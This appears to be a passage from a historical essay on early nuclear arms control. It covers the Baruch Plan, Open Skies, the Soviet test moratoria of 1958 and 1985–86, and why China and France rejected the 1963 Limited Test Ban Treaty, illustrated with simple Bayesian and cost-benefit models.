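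Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a Soviet scientist advising the delegation, had already warned that the omission was a weakness. On 12 October he wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb programme, complaining that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose all verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November, after American criticism, Molotov proposed a fifth point calling for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved it two days later but wanted to keep inspection of general arms cuts, which he considered temporary, separate from permanent atomic inspection.

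Soviet leaders were willing to adjust their position, but Holloway warns that this does not show they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. They may only have wanted a more presentable alternative. Placing inspection within the Security Council system would also have kept it within reach of the Soviet veto.

On 31 December the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote changed little, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

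Gromyko gave the fullest public version of the complaint there in February. He called the American proposals "one-sided" and said they aimed at a monopoly, though he thought no country could keep one indefinitely. He argued that making the ban wait for a complete system of controls would delay it indefinitely. Meanwhile the Americans went on making bombs, which he described as a lever for political pressure on other nations. He also argued that removing the veto would mean assuming from the start that the great powers were the likely violators.

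His points about timing were accurate, since the plan set no date and American production continued. His argument that the General Assembly had already called for an urgent ban was weaker. The Assembly's December resolution did call the ban urgent, but it asked for conventions covering both prohibition and inspection, and the passage he quoted put neither first.

### How long the monopoly would last

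Whether the plan locked in an American lead depends on how long that lead would have lasted without it. Williams (2005) recounts in *The Quick and the Dead* that Groves argued the Soviets would need another one to two decades to build a bomb. The consultants wrote more cautiously that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

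The plan was generous if Groves's forecast was right, because the United States would give up a monopoly that might last until the 1960s in exchange for protection against a distant threat. The consultants expected international control to end the monopoly sooner. A Soviet official who expected a bomb in three or four years would have read the same terms very differently.

If governments had ratified the plan in 1947, a two-year transition would have ended the American monopoly in 1949, about when it ended anyway, while a five-year one would have extended it to 1952. The Americans never said how long the transition would take, so Soviet planners could not rule out the longer one.

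Even the Soviet negotiators may have been unable to make this calculation. Wu suggests they may not have known how well their own bomb programme was going, though the people instructing them presumably did.

Overconfidence also made Washington less willing to bargain. Baruch came to believe that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't." The Soviet Union gained from delay, since each year of talks brought it closer to a bomb, but Groves's view implied that delay would do the United States little harm.

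### Whether Stalin would have accepted other terms

One explanation for the failure is the plan itself. Wu finds that US officials put far more effort into making it secure than into asking what Moscow could accept. They never defined the conditions for giving up their bombs, and they held an atomic test at Bikini in July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had suggested bringing the Soviets into atomic development before suspicion hardened, but he left office in September 1945 and his successors did not follow his advice.

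The demand about the veto may also have made refusal easier. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations Wu cites, thought the demand gave Moscow the "wrong reason" to oppose the plan, because it moved the argument from atomic controls to the political basis of the United Nations. In 1947 Soviet negotiators proposed letting the control body make some decisions by majority vote, but the Americans did not explore which ones.

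The other explanation is that Stalin would have refused any terms. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection.

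The Soviet crash programme is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it looks. The Americans were also building bombs while offering to give them up, and Stalin might have wanted one as insurance in case the talks failed. Gromyko's recollection is ambiguous too, because he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons. Each leader's refusal may have depended on what he expected of the other.

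Sobolev's remark is better evidence because he made it privately, a week before Stalin publicly endorsed strict control, and because it fits how Soviet negotiators later behaved. In 1947 the Commission's majority worked out limits on inspectors' powers, including a warrant requirement for some searches. The Soviet side accepted periodic visits to plants that governments had declared, but it offered almost nothing to help find secret ones. Without that help, the Americans could not have known whether a Soviet bomb programme was still running.

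Nobody tested the more generous bargain, in which the United States would have stopped making bombs at the start and the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors on limited terms. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined," meaning that there were more causes than were necessary to produce it. They also caution that historians have written far less about the Soviet side than the American one.

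On present evidence, a better offer would probably still have failed. But the Soviet complaint about the transition was correct. The plan would have left the United States armed while the Soviet Union gave up its means of catching up. Even a Soviet government with no secret programme would have had reason to object.

### Why inspectors looked dangerous

Lilienthal's consultants had tried to reduce inspection, but their plan still required a great deal of it. The Authority's first job was to find and control the world's uranium, which meant surveying every country that might have some. The Commission's first report went further and called for inspectors to have "unimpeded rights of ingress, egress, and access" throughout every participating nation.

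The Baruch Plan would have ended much of the secrecy the Soviet government relied on. Gromyko said that inspection could not be reconciled with the sovereignty of states. He called international ownership "thoroughly vicious" and said it would lead to interference in countries' internal affairs. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union only five years earlier, and the historian Joseph Lieberman, one of Wu's sources, suggests that the Soviets also had a military reason to object, since foreign officials inside the country might learn which strong points to attack and which weaknesses to exploit.

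The order of steps made inspection more dangerous for the Soviet Union. Inspectors would have arrived while only the United States had atomic bombs. A map of Soviet plants would have been useful to American bomber crews, while the Soviet Union could not have launched an atomic attack on the American plants it knew about. The same map would have been less dangerous if the United States had disarmed first.

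Some Americans hoped that inspection would change Soviet society as well as catch cheats. John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, asked whether the plan might help "to alter Russia's closed society." Acheson discouraged the idea. He also warned one of Baruch's advisers, who wanted more inspection and less international ownership, that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. A Soviet suspicion that inspection could weaken their political system would have had some basis, since an American official had considered the possibility.

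Inspection was still necessary. The consultants thought no programme large enough to matter could be hidden, but American officials misjudged by years how close the Soviet programme was to success because they could not see enough of it from outside.

### Eisenhower's Open Skies offer

President Eisenhower proposed a simpler form of inspection, which became known as Open Skies, at the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. The photographs would make it harder for either side to prepare a surprise attack.

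Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower the same day that the idea was an espionage plot. The premier, Nikolai Bulganin, later objected that it left out American forces and bases abroad and would not by itself reduce any weapons. That year's disarmament talks were already in difficulty, partly because Western governments were backing away from their own proposals after Moscow had moved toward them.

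Open Skies avoided some of the faults of the 1946 Baruch Plan. Both countries now had nuclear weapons, neither would have to disarm first, and both would open their skies at the same time. But the United States would have learned more. Soviet officials could already find much of what they wanted in American newspapers, maps and congressional hearings, while American officials knew little about the number or location of Soviet bombers.

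Khrushchev was therefore right about what the photographs could do, whatever Eisenhower intended. A picture that shows no bombers preparing to take off also shows where the airfield is. Photographs can also reveal military weakness. In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union without permission, and their photographs helped show that the Soviet bomber force was smaller than the US Air Force had feared. This reassured Washington, but it also meant that Moscow could no longer benefit from American overestimates.

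### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman use this difficulty to explain why arms control is rare in general. Inspection strict enough to deter cheating may show a rival more than a state can safely reveal.

A simplified version of the argument has two conditions. Let G be what a state would gain by arming in secret, C the cost of doing so, L what it would lose if the deal collapsed, and p the chance that inspectors catch it. The state has no reason to cheat if:

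p × L ≥ G − C

The second condition is that the harm it suffers from being inspected must be smaller than what it gains from the deal.

Suppose G is 30, C is 10 and L is 40. Inspectors then need at least a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat. Suppose also that the deal is worth 15 to the state that admits them, but inspection good enough to reach 50 per cent would do that state 25 points of harm. The state will refuse. It might accept weaker inspection that did only 10 points of harm, but if that caught cheats 30 per cent of the time, cheating would still pay. In this example, no level of inspection is both acceptable to the inspected state and strong enough to deter cheating.

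A deal becomes possible if the parties have a less dangerous way to watch each other. If satellites provided the same 50 per cent chance with a loss of 5 points, both conditions would hold. A deal also becomes easier if secret arming costs more or gains less, because weaker inspection is then enough. It becomes easier too if the rival can do less with what it learns. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and find that their main results still hold.

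In 1946 nearly all these conditions were unfavorable. A secret bomb would have greatly helped a country facing an American monopoly. Outsiders could not see enough without entering the Soviet Union, and the United States, the rival that would benefit from what inspectors saw, was the only state with atomic bombs. By 1955 the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so an American attack would have been riskier. But photographs could still expose its bomber bases, and it could not retaliate with bombers destroyed on the ground.

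Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three cases: the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They estimate that the failures of arms control in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries.

Iraq is an especially useful case because investigators later learned what it had been hiding. It destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but went on obstructing UN inspectors for years. A government with few weapons left to hide might still fear that inspectors would reveal how to attack it. Iraq had some reason for that fear. American intelligence used the inspection mission to spy on the organizations that protected Saddam Hussein, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of those organizations. But fear of attack does not explain all of Saddam's behaviour, because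 he also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have banned weapons.

The theory is harder to test on Stalin's refusal, because either of two motives would have led him to keep inspectors out. He had a secret bomb programme to hide, and he had good reason to fear showing its plants to the United States. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes a similar problem in arms control today, where adversaries need to prove that they are complying without making themselves more vulnerable to espionage. Designers of verification for AI agreements face the same problem.

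## Test halts announced after the proposer's own tests

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing on its own in March 1958 and again in August 1985, each time calling on the United States to follow. Both times, American officials replied that the Soviets had stopped only after running the tests they wanted.

### How timing changes belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a halt should change a rival's mind. Suppose a proposer is either sincere, meaning that it wants a lasting joint halt, or an opportunist that only wants its rival to stop or to look bad for refusing. Let q be the rival's initial belief that the proposer is sincere, s the chance that a sincere government would announce this particular halt, and o the chance that an opportunist would. After the announcement, the rival should believe the proposer is sincere with probability:

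(q × s) / (q × s + (1 − q) × o)

Suppose an official in a rival state puts the probability that the proposer is sincere at 0.3. The proposer then finishes a series of tests and announces a halt. A sincere government would do this with probability 0.9, but an opportunist would do it with probability 0.8, because its scientists need time to study the results anyway. The official's estimate therefore rises only to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.33.

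Suppose instead that the proposer gives up tests it had planned and needed. Even a sincere government might hesitate to do this (probability 0.6), but an opportunist almost never would (0.05). The official's belief that the proposer is sincere rises to 0.18/0.215, or about 0.84. This halt is persuasive because a sincere government is twelve times as likely as an opportunist to announce it, while the ratio for the halt after a finished series is barely above one.

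A more suspicious official, who starts at 0.05, would reach only 0.39 after seeing the proposer give up planned tests. The official also has to know that the proposer really planned them. Governments keep their test schedules secret, so one that gives up important tests can look the same as one that has none left.

Even an official who is convinced that the proposer is sincere may not want to join. Suppose a joint halt is worth 10 to the official's country if the proposer is sincere and −20 if the proposer is an opportunist. Joining makes sense if the official puts the probability of sincerity at 0.84, but not at 0.33. But if the country needs its own tests so badly that it would lose from a joint halt even with a sincere proposer, no evidence of sincerity will persuade it to join.

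### The Soviet halt of March 1958

In December 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposed in *Letter, Nikolai Bulganin to Dwight D. Eisenhower* (1957) that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stop testing on 1 January. They did not, and the Soviet Union exploded 13 devices between 4 January and 22 March 1958, eight of them in the last ten days. On 31 March it announced that it would stop testing and appealed to the other two to do the same.

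Five days earlier, President Eisenhower had announced details of Hardtack, an American test series planned for the Pacific that summer. He now had to cancel it or test while the Soviet Union was publicly abstaining. Eisenhower (1958) complained to the new Soviet premier, in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, that Moscow had just finished tests "of unprecedented intensity." He added that its promise not to test again had a condition in "small type," under which it might resume if the Americans went ahead with Hardtack.

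The December offer counts against his suspicion. If Washington had accepted it, the Soviet Union would have given up its winter tests too. But Soviet leaders could have expected a refusal, in which case they made the offer without expecting to give up any tests.

American officials had considered doing much the same. Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* records that on 24 March, when intelligence analysts expected a Soviet announcement within days, he suggested that Eisenhower promise a two-year halt, to begin after Hardtack. In Dulles's draft of the announcement, Eisenhower would have told the public that the summer's tests would leave the United States with a strong deterrent and no early need for more tests.

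Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed the idea, as did the Pentagon's civilian and military leaders. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought allies might conclude that the Americans were frightened. Dulles dropped the proposal. In early April he told reporters that the United States could not adopt such a plan merely for propaganda, according to The Press' *Nuclear Test Ban* (1958).

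### Who would have gained in 1958

A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe was meanwhile assessing what each country would lose by stopping. According to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, the panel thought a halt before the end of Hardtack undesirable and practically unworkable. It expected the United States to lead in nearly every weight class of warhead by the end of 1958, but thought the Soviet Union would probably improve faster if testing continued after that, because it was behind. A halt after Hardtack would therefore have slowed the Soviet effort to catch up, which helps explain why Washington cared so much about the date.

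The panel could not agree whether a halt would help or hurt the United States overall. It pointed out that the two countries needed different weapons. American submarine missiles had to fly twice as far as Soviet ones to cover comparable territory, so they needed lighter warheads, while Soviet missiles could carry heavier ones.

The Pentagon gave more weight to these differences. In a memorandum circulated to the National Security Council (Lay, 1958, *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*), Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, expected the Soviet Union to catch up in warhead design whether or not testing stopped, though more slowly under a halt. But a halt would also interrupt American work on missile defence, lighter missiles and cheaper battlefield weapons. He agreed with the Joint Chiefs that it would put the United States at a "distinct disadvantage" unless it came with wider limits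 on weapons. The Pentagon objected to a halt on testing alone, even though it would have prolonged the American lead in warhead design, because it cared more about the weapons it had not finished.

By late April the president's science advisers had concluded that an inspected halt after the Hardtack nuclear tests would serve American military interests. James Killian, the chief adviser, said they also feared that Moscow would next call for a halt to missile tests, where it was ahead. They thought that acting soon on nuclear tests might make it harder for Moscow to do so.

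Dulles was more worried about opinion abroad. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) gave the president the record of a meeting on 26 April. According to that record, Dulles asked whether better warheads were worth "moral isolation" and warned that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years unless it soon showed that it favoured reducing arms.

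On 10 July Eisenhower said he was inclined to have the Atomic Energy Commission add to Hardtack any further tests that it and the Pentagon really needed, because he would probably have to decide on a halt soon (Greene, 1958, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*). Three months after complaining about the timing of the Soviet halt, he was planning to finish US tests before stopping.

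### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In his April letter, Eisenhower had also proposed that technical experts study how to monitor a halt. They met in Geneva that summer and concluded that monitoring was feasible. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, provided the Soviet Union did not resume its own.

The talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union had resumed testing on 30 September and carried out 21 more tests by 3 November, the last two after the talks began. The totals below come from the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington.

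| Year | US tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 (13 by 22 March, 21 from 30 September) |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 (all from 1 September) |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

In mid-October, Dulles told the National Security Council that the Soviet halt had been "phony in the first place," as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 382d (Special) Meeting* records. He reasoned that Moscow could not have expected the Americans to cancel Hardtack. His brother Allen, the director of central intelligence, thought the Soviets had probably been ready to continue testing when they announced the halt.

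This was weak evidence of bad faith. Moscow had said from the start that it might resume testing if the Americans tested, which they then did many times. A sincere government might also have kept its test sites ready in case the United States refused to stop. Allen Dulles told the same meeting that the Soviet Union would need more than 80 further tests to match the American total.

On 7 November Eisenhower protested the latest Soviet tests. He considered the United States free of its pledge but did not resume testing, and for almost 34 months none of the three countries tested. France, which was not part of the halt, tested its first bomb in 1960.

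According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*, Secretary of State Dulles regarded the Soviet announcement of a halt as propaganda to damage the American reputation. The halt still changed American policy. Dulles spent the following months arguing for an American halt against the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission. He and Eisenhower both thought the real danger was the weapons rather than the tests, but that public opinion demanded an end to testing.

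American views on monitoring changed because of American tests. The experts at Geneva had expected to detect underground explosions of 5 kilotons (equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT) with 80 to 90 per cent confidence. Tests in the autumn of 1958 suggested that only explosions of 20 kilotons or more could be detected with that much confidence, and Pentagon officials argued that the planned system was unreliable. Dulles wanted to keep the new data private and let Moscow take the blame if the talks failed. Eisenhower still hoped for a ban on all tests.

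The moratorium began without the inspection network that Washington considered necessary. Bethe's panel had called for about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, which would take about two years to become fully operational. Even with 45 seismic stations, the panel expected about 300 earth tremors a year that nobody could distinguish from underground tests without inspecting the site.

The Soviet Union openly resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out 59 tests in four months, including one of 50 megatons, the equivalent of 50 million tons of TNT. A programme that large suggests months of preparation while the halt was still in force. Bethe's panel had cited an American intelligence estimate from December 1957 that, if Moscow badly needed to test, it would probably denounce a moratorium openly rather than risk getting caught.

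The Soviet commitment did not last, but the resumption of testing is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders intended in 1958. A government that wanted only to embarrass the Americans over Hardtack did not need to go without tests for almost three years. On the other hand, the Americans were not testing either, so the long halt was less of a sacrifice for Moscow than it would have been if the United States had continued. The two sides resumed testing on a larger scale than before and did not agree on a partial test ban until 1963.

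### Gorbachev's halt

In July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. Moscow had given notice months before. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reported that an American group had suggested a moratorium to Moscow in January, after the State Department rejected the group's call for a test ban. By April the Soviet government was ready to begin in August. The early notice gave Washington time to consider joining, but it also gave Soviet laboratories time to finish their most urgent tests.

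President Reagan refused to join the Soviet test halt. He said that the United States lagged behind in perfecting advanced weapons and would accept a permanent ban only once it had caught up, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. The physicist von Hippel, who worked with Soviet scientists on test monitoring, recalls the administration's case in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013). Its spokesmen argued that Moscow had stopped only after deploying a new generation of warheads, while the United States still had to test warheads for its MX and Trident II missiles and wanted to develop an anti-missile laser powered by a nuclear explosion. They also said that nobody could verify a halt.

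Gorbachev replied that stopping had not been easy, because it had interrupted an unfinished test programme. Both sides could have been right, since a laboratory can finish one generation of warheads when it is already working on the next. Fieldhouse and Norris point out in *Nuclear explosions* that seismologists could learn when, where and roughly how large a test was, but not what it was for. Washington therefore could not tell how much Gorbachev had given up.

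Gorbachev gave up more as the Soviet test halt went on. The Soviet Union carried out no tests in 1986, while the United States carried out 14.

| Date | Soviet position |
|---|---|
| 15 January 1986 | Extends the halt to the end of March |
| 13 March 1986 | Will continue after March for as long as the US does not test |
| 11 April 1986 | Declares itself free to resume, a day after a US test |
| 14 May 1986 | Extends the halt to 6 August |
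| 18 August 1986 | Extends the halt to 1 January 1987 |
| 18 December 1986 | Will end the halt after the first US test of 1987 |
| 26 February 1987 | Resumes testing |

How much the four extensions should have changed an American official's mind depends on how likely an opportunist was to grant them. The official's belief in Soviet sincerity had reached 0.33 after the first announcement. If a sincere government would grant each extension with probability 0.8 and an opportunist with probability 0.5, four extensions raise that belief to 0.76. If the opportunist's probability is 0.75 instead, because the publicity is worth a few more months without tests, the belief rises only to 0.38.

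Analysts at the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a US government office that monitored foreign media, studied the speeches and thought the August extension seemed designed mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States (FBIS 1986). The extension could still have been sincere, because a Soviet leader who really wanted a test ban would also have tried to win over Reagan's critics once Reagan had refused.

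After the August extension, State Department spokesman Charles Redman explained the US refusal by saying that a moratorium was "not in our security interests," the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported. If the administration meant this, it would have refused even if it had fully trusted Gorbachev.

### The offer of inspectors

On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that if the United States joined the test halt, American inspectors could visit the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating. The administration had dismissed the halt as a "propaganda ploy," according to Time, but Reagan now sent what his aides called a conciliatory reply and proposed that American and Soviet experts discuss verification. Admitting inspectors would have been a major concession for a government that had refused for 25 years to let foreigners examine its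 most sensitive military sites.

The offer made Reagan more willing to talk about verification, but not to stop testing. Time reported that he was not eager for a total ban even if inspectors could verify it, because the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories wanted to continue their work. That same month the United States exploded a device in Nevada to help develop the anti-missile laser.

American officials invited Soviet experts to bring their own instruments to Nevada and measure a test. They also wanted Moscow to accept better monitoring of two unratified treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of explosions. In August 1986, *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff* (Matlock 1986) made this a test of Soviet sincerity, saying that a government interested in ending tests would work with Washington on verification. But Moscow wanted to verify a halt, while Washington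 wanted to verify limits under which it could keep testing. Experts from the two governments met three times in Geneva that year and made little progress.

### American seismologists near Semipalatinsk

Private groups arranged monitoring of the halt when the governments could not. In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that if the US government did not want to verify the halt, a private organization might. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The council's seismologists began recording near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, on 10 July and set up three stations in all.

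Many members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, disliked letting Americans in while the United States offered nothing in return. Von Hippel recounts that when Gorbachev then asked Velikhov whether the project should go ahead, Velikhov told him the Americans were already in the country.

The stations added to what American instruments could detect from abroad. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a 1979 record in which a seismic array in Norway detected a half-kiloton chemical explosion at Semipalatinsk, some 4,000 kilometres away, during a large earthquake near Alaska. He took this as evidence that the United States could already detect small tests there. But outside observers could still miss small tests. In July 1985 American officials, using data from a newer array in Norway, identified a very small explosion at Semipalatinsk that a leading Swedish observatory did not report.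 Moscow later confirmed carrying out more tests that year than seismologists had agreed on.

Instruments near the site made secret testing there riskier, and their readings could help scientists learn how the local rock carried shock waves. Washington had accused Moscow of exceeding a treaty limit of 150 kilotons, but it needed to know more about the geology to measure large Soviet tests accurately. The administration also complained that Soviet scientists had already got the results they wanted before August 1985, and the stations could not show whether this was true.

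### What changed in Washington

In January 1986, William Casey, the US director of central intelligence, approved a new method for calculating the size of large Soviet tests, which may have lowered earlier estimates by about 20 per cent. The change weakened the charge that Moscow had broken the 150-kiloton limit. Neither the American stations nor the extensions explain the change, because it came nearly six months before the stations began recording and followed years of argument among seismologists about Soviet geology.

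The monitoring had a more visible effect in Congress. Representative Edward Markey displayed the project's first seismograph in the House. On 8 August 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to stop all American tests above one kiloton for a year, if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection. Von Hippel, who had helped arrange the monitoring, believes it meant that verification was no longer an insurmountable obstacle to a ban. But Congress had begun pressing Reagan before then. In December 1985, 46 senators had urged him to resume talks on a test ban, and in February 1986 the House had asked him to submit the two older treaties for ratification.

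The House's moratorium never became law. Reagan instead promised Congress in October that he would seek ratification of the two older treaties, which would still have allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons. In January 1987 he asked the Senate to approve them on condition that they take effect only once he could verify compliance. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February.

Gorbachev declared another halt in October 1991, and Russia kept to it after the Soviet Union broke up. In *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, von Hippel (2026) credits this halt with persuading Congress to end American testing in September 1992. The law allowed up to 15 more tests for safety and reliability, but the Clinton administration decided that it needed none. The second halt succeeded in very different conditions from the first. The United States no longer faced a Soviet rival that might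 use the pause to catch up or pull ahead.

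## Bans that weigh most on states that arrive late

The United States had exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices by the time it stopped testing in 1992. A country that had never exploded one would give up far more by signing the same test ban, because a ban stops newcomers from learning what the leaders already know.

Suppose that a state learns half of what it could about warheads from its first ten tests, half of what remains from the next ten, and so on. On a 100-point scale, a state that has run 40 tests is at 94 and a newcomer is at zero. A complete ban denies the experienced state the last 6 points and the newcomer all 100.

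Now suppose a partial ban allows only underground tests, which cost twice as much as open-air tests. Each state can afford either 20 more open-air tests or 10 more underground ones.

| Rule | State with 40 earlier tests | Newcomer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 98 | 75 | 23 |
| Underground tests only | 97 | 50 | 47 |
| Complete ban | 94 | 0 | 94 |

Under the partial ban, the experienced state loses less than 2 points and the newcomer loses 25, so the gap doubles. These results assume that a state learns less from each test than from the one before, which is not always true. An experienced state with important new weapons still unfinished, as the United States had in 1958, can lose more than a newcomer that only wants a simple bomb.

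### China's rejection of the 1963 treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left out underground tests because the three states had long disagreed over how to inspect for them. When the treaty was signed, the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out hundreds of tests between them, and China had not yet carried out any.

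On 31 July the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world." Taiwan Today's *Agreement to Disagree* (1963), an account hostile to Beijing, quotes the statement at length. The Chinese government accused the three powers of trying to consolidate their nuclear monopoly and bind the hands of the countries they threatened. It also objected that by separating an end to testing from a ban on the weapons, the treaty made it legal to keep producing, stockpiling and using them.

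China wanted every country to renounce nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* lists the four measures that it proposed as a start:

1. Dismantle all foreign military bases and bring home all nuclear weapons held abroad.
2. Create nuclear-free zones, including one covering China, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States.
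3. Stop all trade in nuclear weapons and in the data needed to make them.
4. End all nuclear tests, including underground ones.

On 5 September, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told Kenyan visitors that the three powers no longer needed to test in the atmosphere because they had "already gotten the essential data," according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963). He added that the United States had carried out three underground tests since signing the ban. He argued that countries without the bomb would give up the right to have one and still face nuclear blackmail.

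Moscow had made much the same complaint a year earlier, in August 1962, when the Soviet negotiator Kuznetsov rejected a similar American and British proposal. He said it would give the West a one-sided military advantage because it "legalized" underground tests. The Chinese statement quoted him. The CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963) records the Soviet reply that science moves fast and "what was unacceptable only yesterday might prove most useful today." The Soviet Union had carried out dozens of tests in the second half of 1962, so it had less to lose by 1963, and its change of mind doesn't show that Kuznetsov had been wrong about the terms.

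### Why the underground exemption favoured experience

To test underground, engineers must dig a deep shaft or tunnel, seal it so that radioactive gas cannot escape, and place instruments that can send back their readings before the blast destroys them. They also have to estimate the size of the explosion before they know how deep to dig, which is hard for a team that has never exploded a bomb. In the open air, the team can put the device on a tower, film the fireball and collect debris from the cloud.

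Large weapons are harder to test underground than small ones. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says that President Kennedy pursued limits on testing partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Without tests, a newcomer would find it difficult or impossible to develop the high-yield warheads that ballistic missiles needed. The United States and the Soviet Union had already tested many such weapons in the atmosphere.

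China exploded its first nuclear bomb on a tower in its western desert on 16 October 1964. In June 1967 it dropped a hydrogen bomb of about three megatons from an aircraft. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would have forbidden both tests had China joined it.

The 1963 treaty's exemption for underground tests still left newcomers a way to develop bombs. India signed the treaty and exploded its first device underground in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea later began with underground tests too. The treaty made a first bomb more expensive and a large hydrogen bomb much more so. A complete ban, which China said it wanted, would have put a newcomer that obeyed it at an even greater disadvantage, unless the leading nuclear states had also destroyed their weapons.

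### What else lay behind the Chinese refusal

Washington and Beijing had no diplomatic relations, but their ambassadors met in Warsaw. On 7 August the Chinese ambassador, Wang, told his American counterpart, Cabot, that US forces threatened China from the east and south. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) reports that Wang mentioned Guam, aircraft carriers, submarines, and units with nuclear weapons in Korea and Taiwan. Cabot answered that the treaty was a first step and that general disarmament was impossible without verification.

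Wang also brought a draft joint announcement in which the two governments would propose a nuclear-free zone covering both countries, and the United States would withdraw its bases from the areas around China. If Washington had accepted, China would have had to give up its bomb programme. But Chinese leaders could hardly have expected the United States to leave Japan and South Korea and remove nuclear weapons from its own territory, so the offer posed little risk to the programme.

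Sinha, an official in India's foreign ministry, concluded in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (1964) that China's sweeping demands were a tactic. He thought they gave China a popular justification for building its own bomb while no complete ban existed. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, so he was not a neutral judge, but he had good evidence. In October 1963 the Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons "are a mark of a first-class power" and that China needed tests for its prestige.

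Chinese policy after the first test also supports Sinha. In November 1964 an editorial in the party newspaper, the People's Daily, made clear that China would not join even a treaty that banned underground tests, according to *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965). It was fair to object to the treaty's exemption for underground tests, but removing the exemption would not have persuaded China to join.

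Beijing had other reasons to stay out. In 1957 the Soviet Union had agreed to help China make nuclear weapons, but the Chinese government said that Moscow broke the agreement in June 1959 and refused to supply a sample bomb. By 1963 China could no longer count on its ally to supply the weapons or, in its own view, to protect it. Taiwan's government, which also claimed to represent China, joined the treaty on 23 August 1963, more than three weeks after Beijing had refused. Taiwan's accession therefore cannot explain Beijing's original decision, although the People's Daily later argued that signing as well would have led Beijing into a "two Chinas" trap.

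### France's refusal

France, an American ally, also refused to join the treaty. It had tested its first bomb in 1960 but did not yet have a hydrogen bomb. President Charles de Gaulle said the treaty "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us," according to Time's *Cold War*. He argued that it would neither slow the arms race nor remove the danger of nuclear war, and that France would lose its independence without its own weapons. Time's *France* reports that he later said many countries had agreed to the ban because they had no means of testing anyway.

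In *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, Kennedy acknowledged that signing the treaty would end France's "use of one means of acquiring information relevant to nuclear weapons," but said the United States would explore alternatives to French tests in the three environments the treaty covered. At a press conference, he suggested that the United States might share technology, depending on how far France would cooperate. *Time* reported that Washington wanted the French to accept some form of shared nuclear force in return.

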